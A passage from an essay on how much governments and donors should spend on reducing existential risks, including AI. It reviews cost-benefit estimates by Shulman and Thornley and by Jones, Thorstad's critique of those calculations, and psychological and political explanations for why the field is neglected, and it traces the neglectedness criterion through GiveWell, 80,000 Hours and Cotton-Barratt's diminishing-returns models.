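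The weakest input is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what the estimate means but gives little reason to believe it. With their cautious values, the package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so the estimate has little room for error.

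A single total also hides large differences between the parts. At the same prices, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000, whereas the pathogen network has to lower it by about 1 in 5,300. A government should test each part separately, because some parts could fail even if the whole passed.

One argument for funding pandemic measures relies on past pandemics rather than guesses about unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost.

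If Shulman and Thornley are right, the public-goods model can't fully explain the neglect. In the model, each country spends until another dollar no longer benefits its own people, yet by their figures the richest country spends far less than that. They attribute part of this to psychology and part to a free-rider problem inside the country. Most people would benefit from a safer world, but hardly anyone has a personal interest in campaigning for one, because the campaigner bears much of the burden and receives a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians also have little incentive to take up the cause.

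Smaller countries fit the original model better. A country with a fifth of America's population and the same value per life would gain only about $129 billion from the package, too little to justify buying it alone. Shulman and Thornley accept that some measures need a coalition, such as a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. This would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

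Shulman and Thornley leave a small role for future generations. Some measures, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people alive today. Governments could still fund them with what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed these rules would lower existential risk almost as much as one that put enormous weight on future people, because the best measures would already have funding and the rest would add little.

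How little safety would be added by the extra spending that only future people could justify depends on how fast returns diminish. In the logarithmic model, raising spending from *a* to 20*a* gives each country a benefit of 3.0*a*, and raising it from 20*a* to 2,000*a* adds another 4.6*a*. The extra spending would therefore buy more safety than the earlier increase did. Shulman and Thornley's argument requires returns to diminish faster than that. They give one reason this might happen, which is that measures often overlap. If safer laboratories and early detection would each halve the danger from engineered pathogens on their own, whichever is introduced second removes only half as much risk as the first.

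### Jones on spending against AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums for AI alone, also without counting future generations. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

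How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. If *m* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, Jones's condition for the best *m* is

*m*/(1 − *m*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *η* is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, which would justify spending a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

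His full model lets effectiveness change as spending rises. In the baseline, there is a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

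| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending reduced it too little. In the baseline case, an initial risk of 0.1 per cent is low enough to make the best level zero. A risk of human extinction can therefore be real without justifying any spending. The averages depend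 on the ranges he chose, because nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI over a decade, or about $1 billion a year. The figures differ mostly because Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of work they can name, while Jones assumes a smooth curve on which more spending always reduces risk further. A society could accept his valuation of the danger and still not find $310 billion worth of useful work to fund each year. His model also has a single decision-maker, so nobody can free ride.

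### How large a future the protection saves

In the table of 20 countries, living people receive 1 per cent of the benefits, and the best level of spending depends heavily on that share. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that advocates often overestimate how much future there is to save, because they forget that preventing extinction this century does not prevent it in the next.

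If every century has the same population and the same risk of extinction *r*, the expected number of centuries, counting the present one, is 1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …, which equals 1/*r*. The present century's share of all expected life is therefore *r*, which can stand in for *s*. A risk of 1 per cent per century gives the 1 per cent in the table. A risk of 20 per cent raises the share to 20 per cent and cuts the optimum from 2,000*a* to 100*a*. Separate countries then supply 1 per cent of the optimum instead of 0.05 per cent, and a world government supplies 20 per cent. The shortfall between countries is unchanged, but most of the shortfall between generations disappears. People who think the danger is very high therefore have less reason to value the distant future, because they should expect humanity to see less of it.

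Thorstad first criticizes a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives, and concluded that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this holds only if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about 2 in a million. Many advocates put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. The reduction Bostrom presents as tiny would therefore require almost complete safety for ten million centuries.

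Thorstad also recalculates a well-known estimate for biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that $250 billion would lower the risk of human extinction from a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its existing level, and that a population of 10 billion would otherwise survive for a million years. One of their three models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century, and the spending still lowering risk only in the present century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. Governments often pay that much for a year of life, but Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of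 life for about $100.

The usual argument treats extinction as far worse than a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people, because survivors could rebuild the population. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept that all lives count equally regardless of when people live, but doubt that the population would always recover fully. They also doubt that saving lives is the cheapest way to make the future population larger, since a permanent increase in natural resources might do more. If so, concern for future people would not by itself be a reason to prioritise extinction over other problems.

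The main reply to Thorstad is what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon become and remain very low. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in each later one, humanity can expect about 8,000 further centuries, compared with 4 if the risk stays at 20 per cent. Surviving this century is then extremely valuable. Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work Jones summarises, give an economic reason to expect such a fall. Humanity may be advanced enough to face grave risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. In the public-goods model, greater wealth would raise *a*, and therefore spending. But it would not stop free riding or give later generations any more reason to pay for their own descendants' protection, so wealth would have to grow faster than new dangers appeared.

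Another possible reply is that some protection lasts. A treaty can collapse within decades, but a research finding can stay useful as long as people can read it and the danger still exists. If research lowers the risk in many centuries, its value is closer to Thorstad's figures for a lasting reduction in risk than to his figures for a reduction in a single century. Thorstad doubts, however, that anything people do today could greatly reduce risks in the distant future.

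Governments can also set the dispute aside, since the calculations by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones hold even if only people alive today count. Donors who want to help people anywhere can't do this so easily. Cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives on average, so Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package costs about $80,000 per life. That is cheap for a government that values each life at $7 million or more, but it is 16 times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, which could be $5,000 by an estimate Thorstad cites. The package's $10 billion for AI would save lives at the same cost as the nets if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. A donor who doubts it would lower the risk that much would have to count the value of future generations to prefer AI safety to malaria nets.

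## Other causes of the neglect, and whether it signals a poor cause

Free riding between countries cannot explain all of the neglect, since by Shulman and Thornley's figures the United States spends too little even when only its own citizens' safety is counted. The other causes determine whether the scarcity of research is an opportunity for donors or a sign that the cause is a poor one.

### When neglect counts in a field's favour

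Neglect is a reason to fund a field only if the cause of the neglect is unrelated to how much the problem matters and how far extra work would help. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible research fields are worth funding. If researchers choose by fashion alone, they ignore good and bad fields at the same rate, and a fifth of the ignored fields are worth funding. If they instead have some judgement, and ignore 90 per cent of the bad fields but only 30 per cent of the good ones, they ignore 72 bad fields and 6 good ones, and work on 8 bad fields and 14 good ones. Fewer than 8 per cent of the ignored fields are then worth funding, compared with 64 per cent of the fields they work on.

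A donor who cannot tell good fields from bad should then prefer the ignored ones only if a dollar achieves more than eight times as much in a good ignored field as in a good popular one. If returns are logarithmic and the problems are equal in size, this is true only when the popular field has more than eight times as much money as the ignored one.

The donor can improve on these odds by finding out why researchers ignore a particular field. The reason also affects what to fund. If few people have heard of the problem, publicity may do more than research. If nobody knows how to begin, someone first has to turn the problem into questions that others can answer.

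### Bostrom's explanations

The most favourable explanation Bostrom offered in 2002 is that the technologies are new, because a subject can be new whatever its worth. But this kind of neglect tends to end by itself as technologies arrive and other people notice their dangers and start work, so an early donor mainly brings research forward. The donor also has to guess which technologies will arrive. In a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He described bacteria-sized robots that could copy themselves and eat up the biosphere, which nobody has yet built. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down.

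University departments can neglect an important subject because it is interdisciplinary, so that explanation is also favourable to the case for funding. A lack of research methods is harder to interpret. Bostrom warned in 2013 that new money might favour minor risks suited to familiar methods, which suggests that the gravest risks lacked such methods. Methods may be missing because the problem is impossible or because hardly anyone has tried to develop them. Scientists can use past small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but most existential risks have no such smaller precedents.

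The large literature on genocide counts against Bostrom's remaining explanation, an aversion to depressing topics. He also suggested in the same paper that people may find existential risks hard to take seriously because they have never witnessed such a disaster.

### Experiments on how people judge risk

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, collected experiments that support this suggestion. He starts with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Many people on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and managers there seem to treat the losses from the worst recent flood as the most they could suffer. Yudkowsky argues that people may likewise underestimate the chance of human extinction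 because it has never happened.

But some of the research he cites shows that people severely overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and that vivid details make an event seem more likely. In one experiment, business students about to visit Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home. Another group offered $7.44 for insurance on the complete trip, including that flight. A detailed story about the end of the world could likewise make people overestimate the danger, so the heuristic doesn't always lead to neglect.

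People show scope insensitivity when their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a problem. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and choose an amount based on how the picture makes them feel.

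The same thing happens with human lives. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the amount people would pay only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If willingness to pay kept growing at that rate, a disaster that killed a million times as many people would attract only about 20 times as much money. This is a long extrapolation from one survey, but it shows how existential risks could receive too little money even if everyone cared about them.

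Scope insensitivity has nothing to do with a field's worth, so neglect that results from it supports the case for funding the field. However, scope insensitivity should reduce spending on every very large problem, including malaria, not just existential risk. The evidence for it also comes from surveys of what people would pay, and scientists may choose their topics differently.

Yudkowsky's last example is the most relevant to whether neglect signals a poor cause. In one experiment, smoke came from under a door while people waited in a room. When people waited alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three ordinary participants waited together, somebody reported it only 38 per cent of the time, although the figure would have been 98 per cent if each had acted as people did alone. When one participant waited with two actors who deliberately ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10 per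 cent of the time. One explanation is that people look to each other for signs of danger and see that everyone else appears calm.

Yudkowsky suggests that people copy others' inaction when they ask why nobody else is acting on an existential risk. If he is right, the inaction of a thousand people may be no better evidence against the cause than that of the first few, because the rest were copying. A donor should therefore count independent judgements, not just the people who stayed away.

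He also warns against using psychology to dismiss opponents. Showing that they are wrong about a risk requires finding factual errors in their case, not just listing biases. The experiments show how people could neglect a serious danger, but they are not evidence that any particular danger is serious.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how people judge extinction. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as judging extinction "uniquely bad", since only extinction removes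 the chance of recovery.

Other participants saw versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the text pointed out the long-term consequences, or survival led to a long and extremely happy future. The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
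|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future, which could partly explain why society spends so little on existential risk. This fits the publication counts, since there are many publications on nuclear war and pandemics but few on extinction as such. It explains less about any neglect of the catastrophes themselves, because someone who thinks losing 80 per cent of humanity is nearly as bad as losing everyone has nearly as much reason to prevent the smaller loss.

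Pointing out the long-term consequences roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so some had probably overlooked those consequences. But half of the British participants and about 60 per cent of the Americans still disagreed after the reminder. Some of them may hold a different view of what makes extinction bad. If their view is right, the stakes are smaller than Bostrom claims, and the neglect partly reflects a judgement about importance.

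Schubert and colleagues recruited only 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. These participants may have chosen the cause because they already found extinction uniquely bad, or they may have learned to see it that way afterwards.

In surveys conducted between 2022 and 2024, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*) found little sign that ordinary people think extinction too unlikely or too hard to prevent, beliefs that could help explain the neglect. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. In one American survey, 92 per cent said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The median respondent in that survey thought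 the world spent 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11 per cent.

When Americans ranked eight issues, they put preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 per cent for preventing it to become society's highest priority.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This question made the larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and lowered the probability at which people would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20 to 9.5 per cent. It didn't change how they divided resources between preventing extinction and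 other issues.

In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Their priorities matched those of the untrained group, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the untrained group.

The surveys make it unlikely that the public neglects extinction because it considers the risk remote. They are weaker evidence on tractability because, as Coleman and colleagues acknowledge, someone may think the risk is reducible in principle and still doubt that anyone can find measures that work. People may also care more about those who are suffering now. And the officials, foundations and scientists who divide up research money could think differently from the public.

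### Why governments pass over rare disasters

Societies can learn from experience to manage a shared resource such as a fishery. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that rare catastrophes are a different kind of problem, which people misperceive and mismanage for psychological and political reasons. The public often worries more than experts about dangers people have experienced, but Wiener says experts worry more about rare catastrophes.

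The later surveys only partly fit this. The American public's median estimate of 5 per cent is close to the 6 per cent that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. The two groups disagree about priority, since many experts would make preventing extinction the top priority at much lower probabilities than the public would. Wiener also warns that precautions against one rare disaster can misplace priorities or increase the risk of another, so neglect does not justify funding every proposed precaution.

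People may also respond to a danger too late. *High impact low probability events*, a 2026 review, describes people who prepare too little before a disaster and overreact afterwards. The shift towards pandemic research in 2020 fits this pattern. So low spending on a danger that has not yet struck is weak evidence that the danger is small.

A government may also protect some lives less than others because it cannot predict how many will be lost. Suppose one hazard kills about 10,000 people every year, while another has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing a million. Both kill 10,000 people a year on average. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue that society will usually take more care over the first hazard, although there is no ethical reason to treat the two differently.

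They give two main reasons. The first is that common ways of estimating low probabilities tend to give figures that are too low. In the example, the second hazard has a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in 30 years of records, so an official who relied on the records would probably put the risk at zero. The second reason is that people have rational incentives to act as if the probability were even lower than it is. A minister in the example who serves for five years has a 95 per cent chance of leaving office before the disaster, and may get no credit for preventing it.

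Lipsitch and colleagues call the result a market failure, which regulation or compulsory liability insurance might correct. They add that risks that one person or company can't predict can become predictable for a whole society. For example, one laboratory may never have an accident, but a regulator can count accidents across thousands of laboratories. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because there is only one humanity to observe.

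Uncertainty about how much is needed to prevent a disaster can stop people from cooperating, even when they know the disaster is possible. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated catastrophe. When they knew that the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of groups would have averted it. When they knew only that the threshold was uncertain, with an average of $120, the share fell to 30 per cent. This supports funding research into how much protection governments need, provided such research can give a reasonably precise answer.

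### Careers and open questions

Researchers also have career reasons to avoid a new field. In the interview by Wiblin and Harris, Robert Wiblin describes a trade-off between doing the most valuable research, which may mean creating a new field, and advancing quickly in academia, which usually means joining a recognised one. Owen Cotton-Barratt worries that people who spend years working only towards a permanent post never learn to judge which questions matter. He suggests that they devote at least 10 or 20 per cent of their attention to working out which ones do.

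If career pressure causes the neglect, a donor can pay for posts and fellowships and expect good people to take them. But Cotton-Barratt also defends researchers who follow their own interests. He thinks a good researcher's boredom with a question often keeps them out of dead ends. If so, able people's lack of interest in a subject is some evidence against it, even if they have never examined it carefully.

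Gertler blames the neglect on a lack of ways into the field. In *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, he adds that beetle research is probably easier to publish, but says he has no good guess about which topic would more easily win a grant for someone with a good idea. If grants are equally easy to win for both topics, more grant money would not remove the main obstacle.

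A few people who state a problem well could attract many others to work on it. For AI, Cotton-Barratt proposes that some researchers work out exactly what it means for a system to be safe. Engineers who like building to a specification would then know what to do, and critics who thought the specification was wrong could try to improve it. The approach fails if nobody can write a useful specification, and he allows that writing one may be harder than building a safe system.

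### The possibility that others were right

Some of the people who stayed away may have had good reasons. In 2002 an AI researcher could reasonably have thought that superintelligence was so distant that any safety method would be obsolete before anyone needed it, or doubted that anyone could test a way of controlling a machine that nobody knew how to build. Even Kelsey Piper, who thought the shortage of research bizarre, called reducing these risks a series of uphill battles and added, as quoted by Gertler, "No wonder it's more rewarding to study dung beetles." If difficulty drives researchers away, neglect is a sign of low tractability.

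This explanation is most convincing where success would bring ordinary rewards. A political scientist who found a reliable way to prevent wars between great powers would become famous, and governments would have selfish reasons to use it. Neither obscurity nor career pressure would keep scholars from looking for such a method, so if few people work on a question like that, it is probably very hard.

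Difficulty does not always keep researchers away from a problem. Thousands of scientists have worked on nuclear fusion for decades without supplying commercial electricity. They could build careers on it because universities and governments consider fusion a respectable problem. A hard problem that these institutions don't consider respectable may have far fewer researchers, even if its prospects are just as good.

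A donor may still fund a very hard problem because the stakes are enormous, but its neglect is no longer a reason to fund it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The lack of published rejections proves little, because people who decide that a subject is hopeless seldom write a paper saying so. A donor can learn more by asking researchers who considered the field why they left it, and by comparing the field with others. Astronomers search for asteroids even though an impact large enough to end humanity is extremely rare, so a low probability alone does not keep scientists away from a risk when they have a method for studying it.

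The explanations also make different predictions about what happens when conditions change:

| Explanation of the neglect | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The technology is new | Attention grows as the technology develops, even without special funding |
| The field has no workable questions | Researchers arrive once somebody states some |
| Careers reward other subjects | Researchers arrive once posts, journals and grants exist |
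| The danger is remote | Informed people who examine the arguments remain unconvinced |
| Research cannot help | Money produces papers, but nobody can use the results to reduce the risk |

### AI risk before and after 2015

Before 2015, few people had studied AI risk closely, so the fact that most didn't work on it is weak evidence that the cause was poor. Yudkowsky recalls that when he first compared technologies, AI gave him "not the least anxiety", because he expected such large benefits from it. He changed his mind after working through the problems in detail. This is only one case, and people who studied the risk and remained unconvinced had less reason to write about it, but it shows that even an enthusiast could overlook the danger without having examined it.

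At least one charity evaluator, GiveWell, examined the Singularity Institute, an early organisation working on AI risk, and declined to recommend it in 2012. That decision was about a single organisation, which could have been weak even if the problem it worked on was important.

Attention and funding then grew quickly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and in January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research. In 2018, Cotton-Barratt told Wiblin and Harris that many places besides his own institute were giving the subject some attention. *Democratising Risk* describes the study of existential risk as still relatively small but much larger than ten years earlier. Counts by Jehn and colleagues suggest that the number of documents on AI alone rose from two or three a year around 2010 to nearly 40 in 2023.

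One would expect this growth if researchers had stayed away because the field was new, lacked research questions or offered poor career incentives. The growth does not show which of these mattered most, because the technology, the funding and the research questions all developed in the same years. It also does not refute the view that research cannot help, since $10 million would produce papers in almost any field. More capable AI systems have made it harder to call the danger remote, but research may still be unable to reduce it. To test whether research helps, a donor would have to check whether developers or governments use the findings and whether this makes AI systems safer.

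Any remaining shortage of researchers is now better evidence against the work than it was in 2005. An AI researcher who ignored the risk then had probably never considered it, while one who ignores it today has probably heard the arguments and could apply for a grant. That researcher may simply earn more by building AI systems, however. A donor who finds the field short of people therefore has more reason than before to ask those who turned it down why they did.

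## From resources already spent to the value of the next dollar

A field may lack money for reasons unrelated to its worth. A donor who has established that this is true of a field still knows only what others have spent on it, and needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Effective altruists usually estimate this by comparing problems on their importance, tractability (how well a problem responds to extra effort) and neglectedness. Neglect is a good guide to the value of the next dollar only if returns diminish in a particular way.

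### Where the criterion came from

The criterion grew out of GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's search for opportunities beyond the global health charities it usually recommended. *Strategic cause selection*, a 2012 GiveWell post, observed that large foundations choose their causes almost entirely "from the heart" and think critically only about what to do next. It proposed four tests for a good cause. There should be a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be. The people who would benefit should be unable to bring about the change themselves, either by paying for it or by pressuring governments. Few other strong philanthropists should be working on the cause, and those who are should be getting good results.

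The test about other philanthropists is an early version of neglectedness. As an example, GiveWell described a philanthropist it had heard of who wanted to avoid global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities. GiveWell thought this reasoning was partly valid, but added that good results from existing funders suggest there is room for more money.

In May 2012, *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky 2012) proposed choosing causes by a combination of "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, kept global health as the top priority but also listed global catastrophic risks. Among the 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, work on climate change was moderately popular, but only two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats and none on any other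 such risk. Karnofsky gave a brief version of the public-goods argument for funding this work. He thought these risks suited philanthropy because it was hard to name anyone else with good incentives to invest enough in preventing them. Governments have some incentive, he wrote, but no natural interest group lobbies them to prepare.

A year later, GiveWell (2013) planned to ask what each problem is, what people could do about it and who else is working on it. It wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability, and called this quality "room for more philanthropy". The phrase resembles "room for more funding", GiveWell's term for a charity's ability to use more donations well.

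Open Philanthropy, which was called GiveWell Labs until 2014 and is now Coefficient Giving, rated causes in its early reviews on importance, tractability and crowdedness. It expected global catastrophic risks as a group to be low in tractability, because humanity has little experience of such threats and a funder would struggle to know whether it was making a difference. It tentatively decided that the risks were important and neglected enough to outweigh this.

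80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, adopted the same three factors. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, presented them to a wider public in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. Robert Wiblin wrote the organisation's own guide to the framework, first published in April 2016.

None of GiveWell's three posts mentions Bostrom. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits Coefficient Giving with creating the framework. It refers to Bostrom on how to measure scale, including his view that existential risk is the key yardstick of long-run welfare, but not on neglectedness. The written evidence suggests that the neglectedness criterion arose separately from Bostrom's 2002 footnote about what a million dollars could do, although his ideas could have reached GiveWell in conversation, which would leave no citation. People from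 the two lines of thought were soon working together. In 2012 GiveWell was already advising Nick Beckstead and a few volunteers who were collecting information on organisations that work on catastrophic risks. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, later helped 80,000 Hours make its framework quantitative.

### Three ratios and what they hide

80,000 Hours writes the good done by an extra dollar as a product of three ratios:

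good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

It calls them scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying the three cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, or marginal value.

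Suppose that solving a health problem completely would save a million years of healthy life, so each per cent solved saves 10,000. The field spends $20 million a year. Increasing that spending by 1 per cent would cost $200,000 and solve another 0.05 per cent of the problem, saving 500 healthy years at $400 each. If the field already spent $2 billion a year, and scale and solvability were the same, each healthy year would cost $40,000.

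Let *V* be the good of solving the whole problem and *p*(*R*) the share of the problem that total resources *R* solve. The good done by *R* is then *B*(*R*) = *V*·*p*(*R*). Scale is *V*, solvability is *R*·*p*′(*R*) and neglectedness is 1/*R*. Their product is *V*·*p*′(*R*), which is the slope *B*′(*R*).

The formula is true by definition, so it also holds for problems where neglect is no advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard. Each load costs about the same to haul away, so *p*′(*R*) is constant. After ten loads, neglectedness is a tenth of what it was after one, but solvability is ten times as high, so the next load is worth as much as before.

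The value of the next dollar rises in proportion to neglect only if solvability stays about the same however much people have already spent. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative score for solvability with the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests a share of 10 to 100 per cent for problems where progress is easy, and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow.

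Comparing two diseases shows how much this term matters. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis, but Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* puts annual research funding at over $80 billion for cancer and $800 million for tuberculosis. Cancer research therefore receives about 100 times as much money in total, and about 12.5 times as much per death. If doubling the research money would prevent the same share of deaths from either disease, the next dollar would do 12.5 times as much good on tuberculosis, because the doubling would prevent an eighth as many deaths at a hundredth of the cost.

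That assumption could be wrong. Existing drugs cure most cases of tuberculosis, so many of the deaths happen because people go untreated, which more research might not fix. If doubling research would prevent 15 per cent of cancer deaths but only 1 per cent of tuberculosis deaths, the next dollar should go to cancer.

Coefficient Giving has evidence on all three terms for lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year. Philanthropists spent only about $10 million to $15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving launched a fund in 2024. There was also evidence that action works. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the local authorities responded, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. Hardly any work on existential risk has measured results like this, so donors there depend much more on a general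 theory of how returns diminish.

### Why each doubling might be worth the same

*Cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) collects a series of posts that supply such a theory. Cotton-Barratt starts with problems that someone needs to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture. In his model, a problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and spending achieves nothing until the total reaches *D*, when the problem is completely solved.

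Nobody knows *D*, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing *D*. He then assumes for simplicity that the probability is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that *D* is as likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 billion and $100 billion.

If *x* and *y* are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance that total spending *R* is enough to solve the problem is

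*P*(*R*) = ln(*R*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Doubling *R* adds ln(2) to the top of the fraction, so every doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount. The slope, 1/(*R*·ln(*y*/*x*)), is inversely proportional to *R*. Solvability, which is *R* times the slope, is therefore 1/ln(*y*/*x*) at every level of spending, as the neglect argument requires.

Suppose the difficulty could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, so that ln(*y*/*x*) is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. The table shows what another $10 million would do.

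| Already spent | Chance that this much is enough | Percentage points added by another $10 million | Chance that another $10 million succeeds, given no success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 17% | 5.0 | 6.0% |
| $100 million | 33% | 0.69 | 1.0% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0.07 | 0.14% |
| $10 billion | 67% | 0.007 | 0.02% |

If $10 million has already been spent, another $10 million doubles the total and adds ln(2)/13.8, or 5.0 percentage points. If $1 billion has already been spent, the same amount raises the total by only 1 per cent and adds ln(1.01)/13.8, or 0.07 points, about 70 times less.

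A donor can usually see whether a problem is still open, so the last column is more useful. If $1 billion has not solved the problem, every difficulty below $1 billion is ruled out, and the remaining probability covers three orders of magnitude instead of six. The chance that another $10 million succeeds is then ln(1.01)/ln(1,000), or 0.14 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent in the field that has spent $10 million. A donor should prefer the billion-dollar field only if solving its problem would be worth more than about 42 times as much as solving the other field's.

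The pattern also holds when there is no highest plausible difficulty. Cotton-Barratt considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, and the chance that another dollar brings success is again proportional to 1/*R*.

### What the model implies about tractability and timing

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, turns these chances into benefits. Somebody will probably solve a solvable research problem eventually, so extra money mainly brings the solution forward. His simplest formula for the benefit per dollar is

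*B* × *p* / (*R*₀ × ln(*y*/*z*)).

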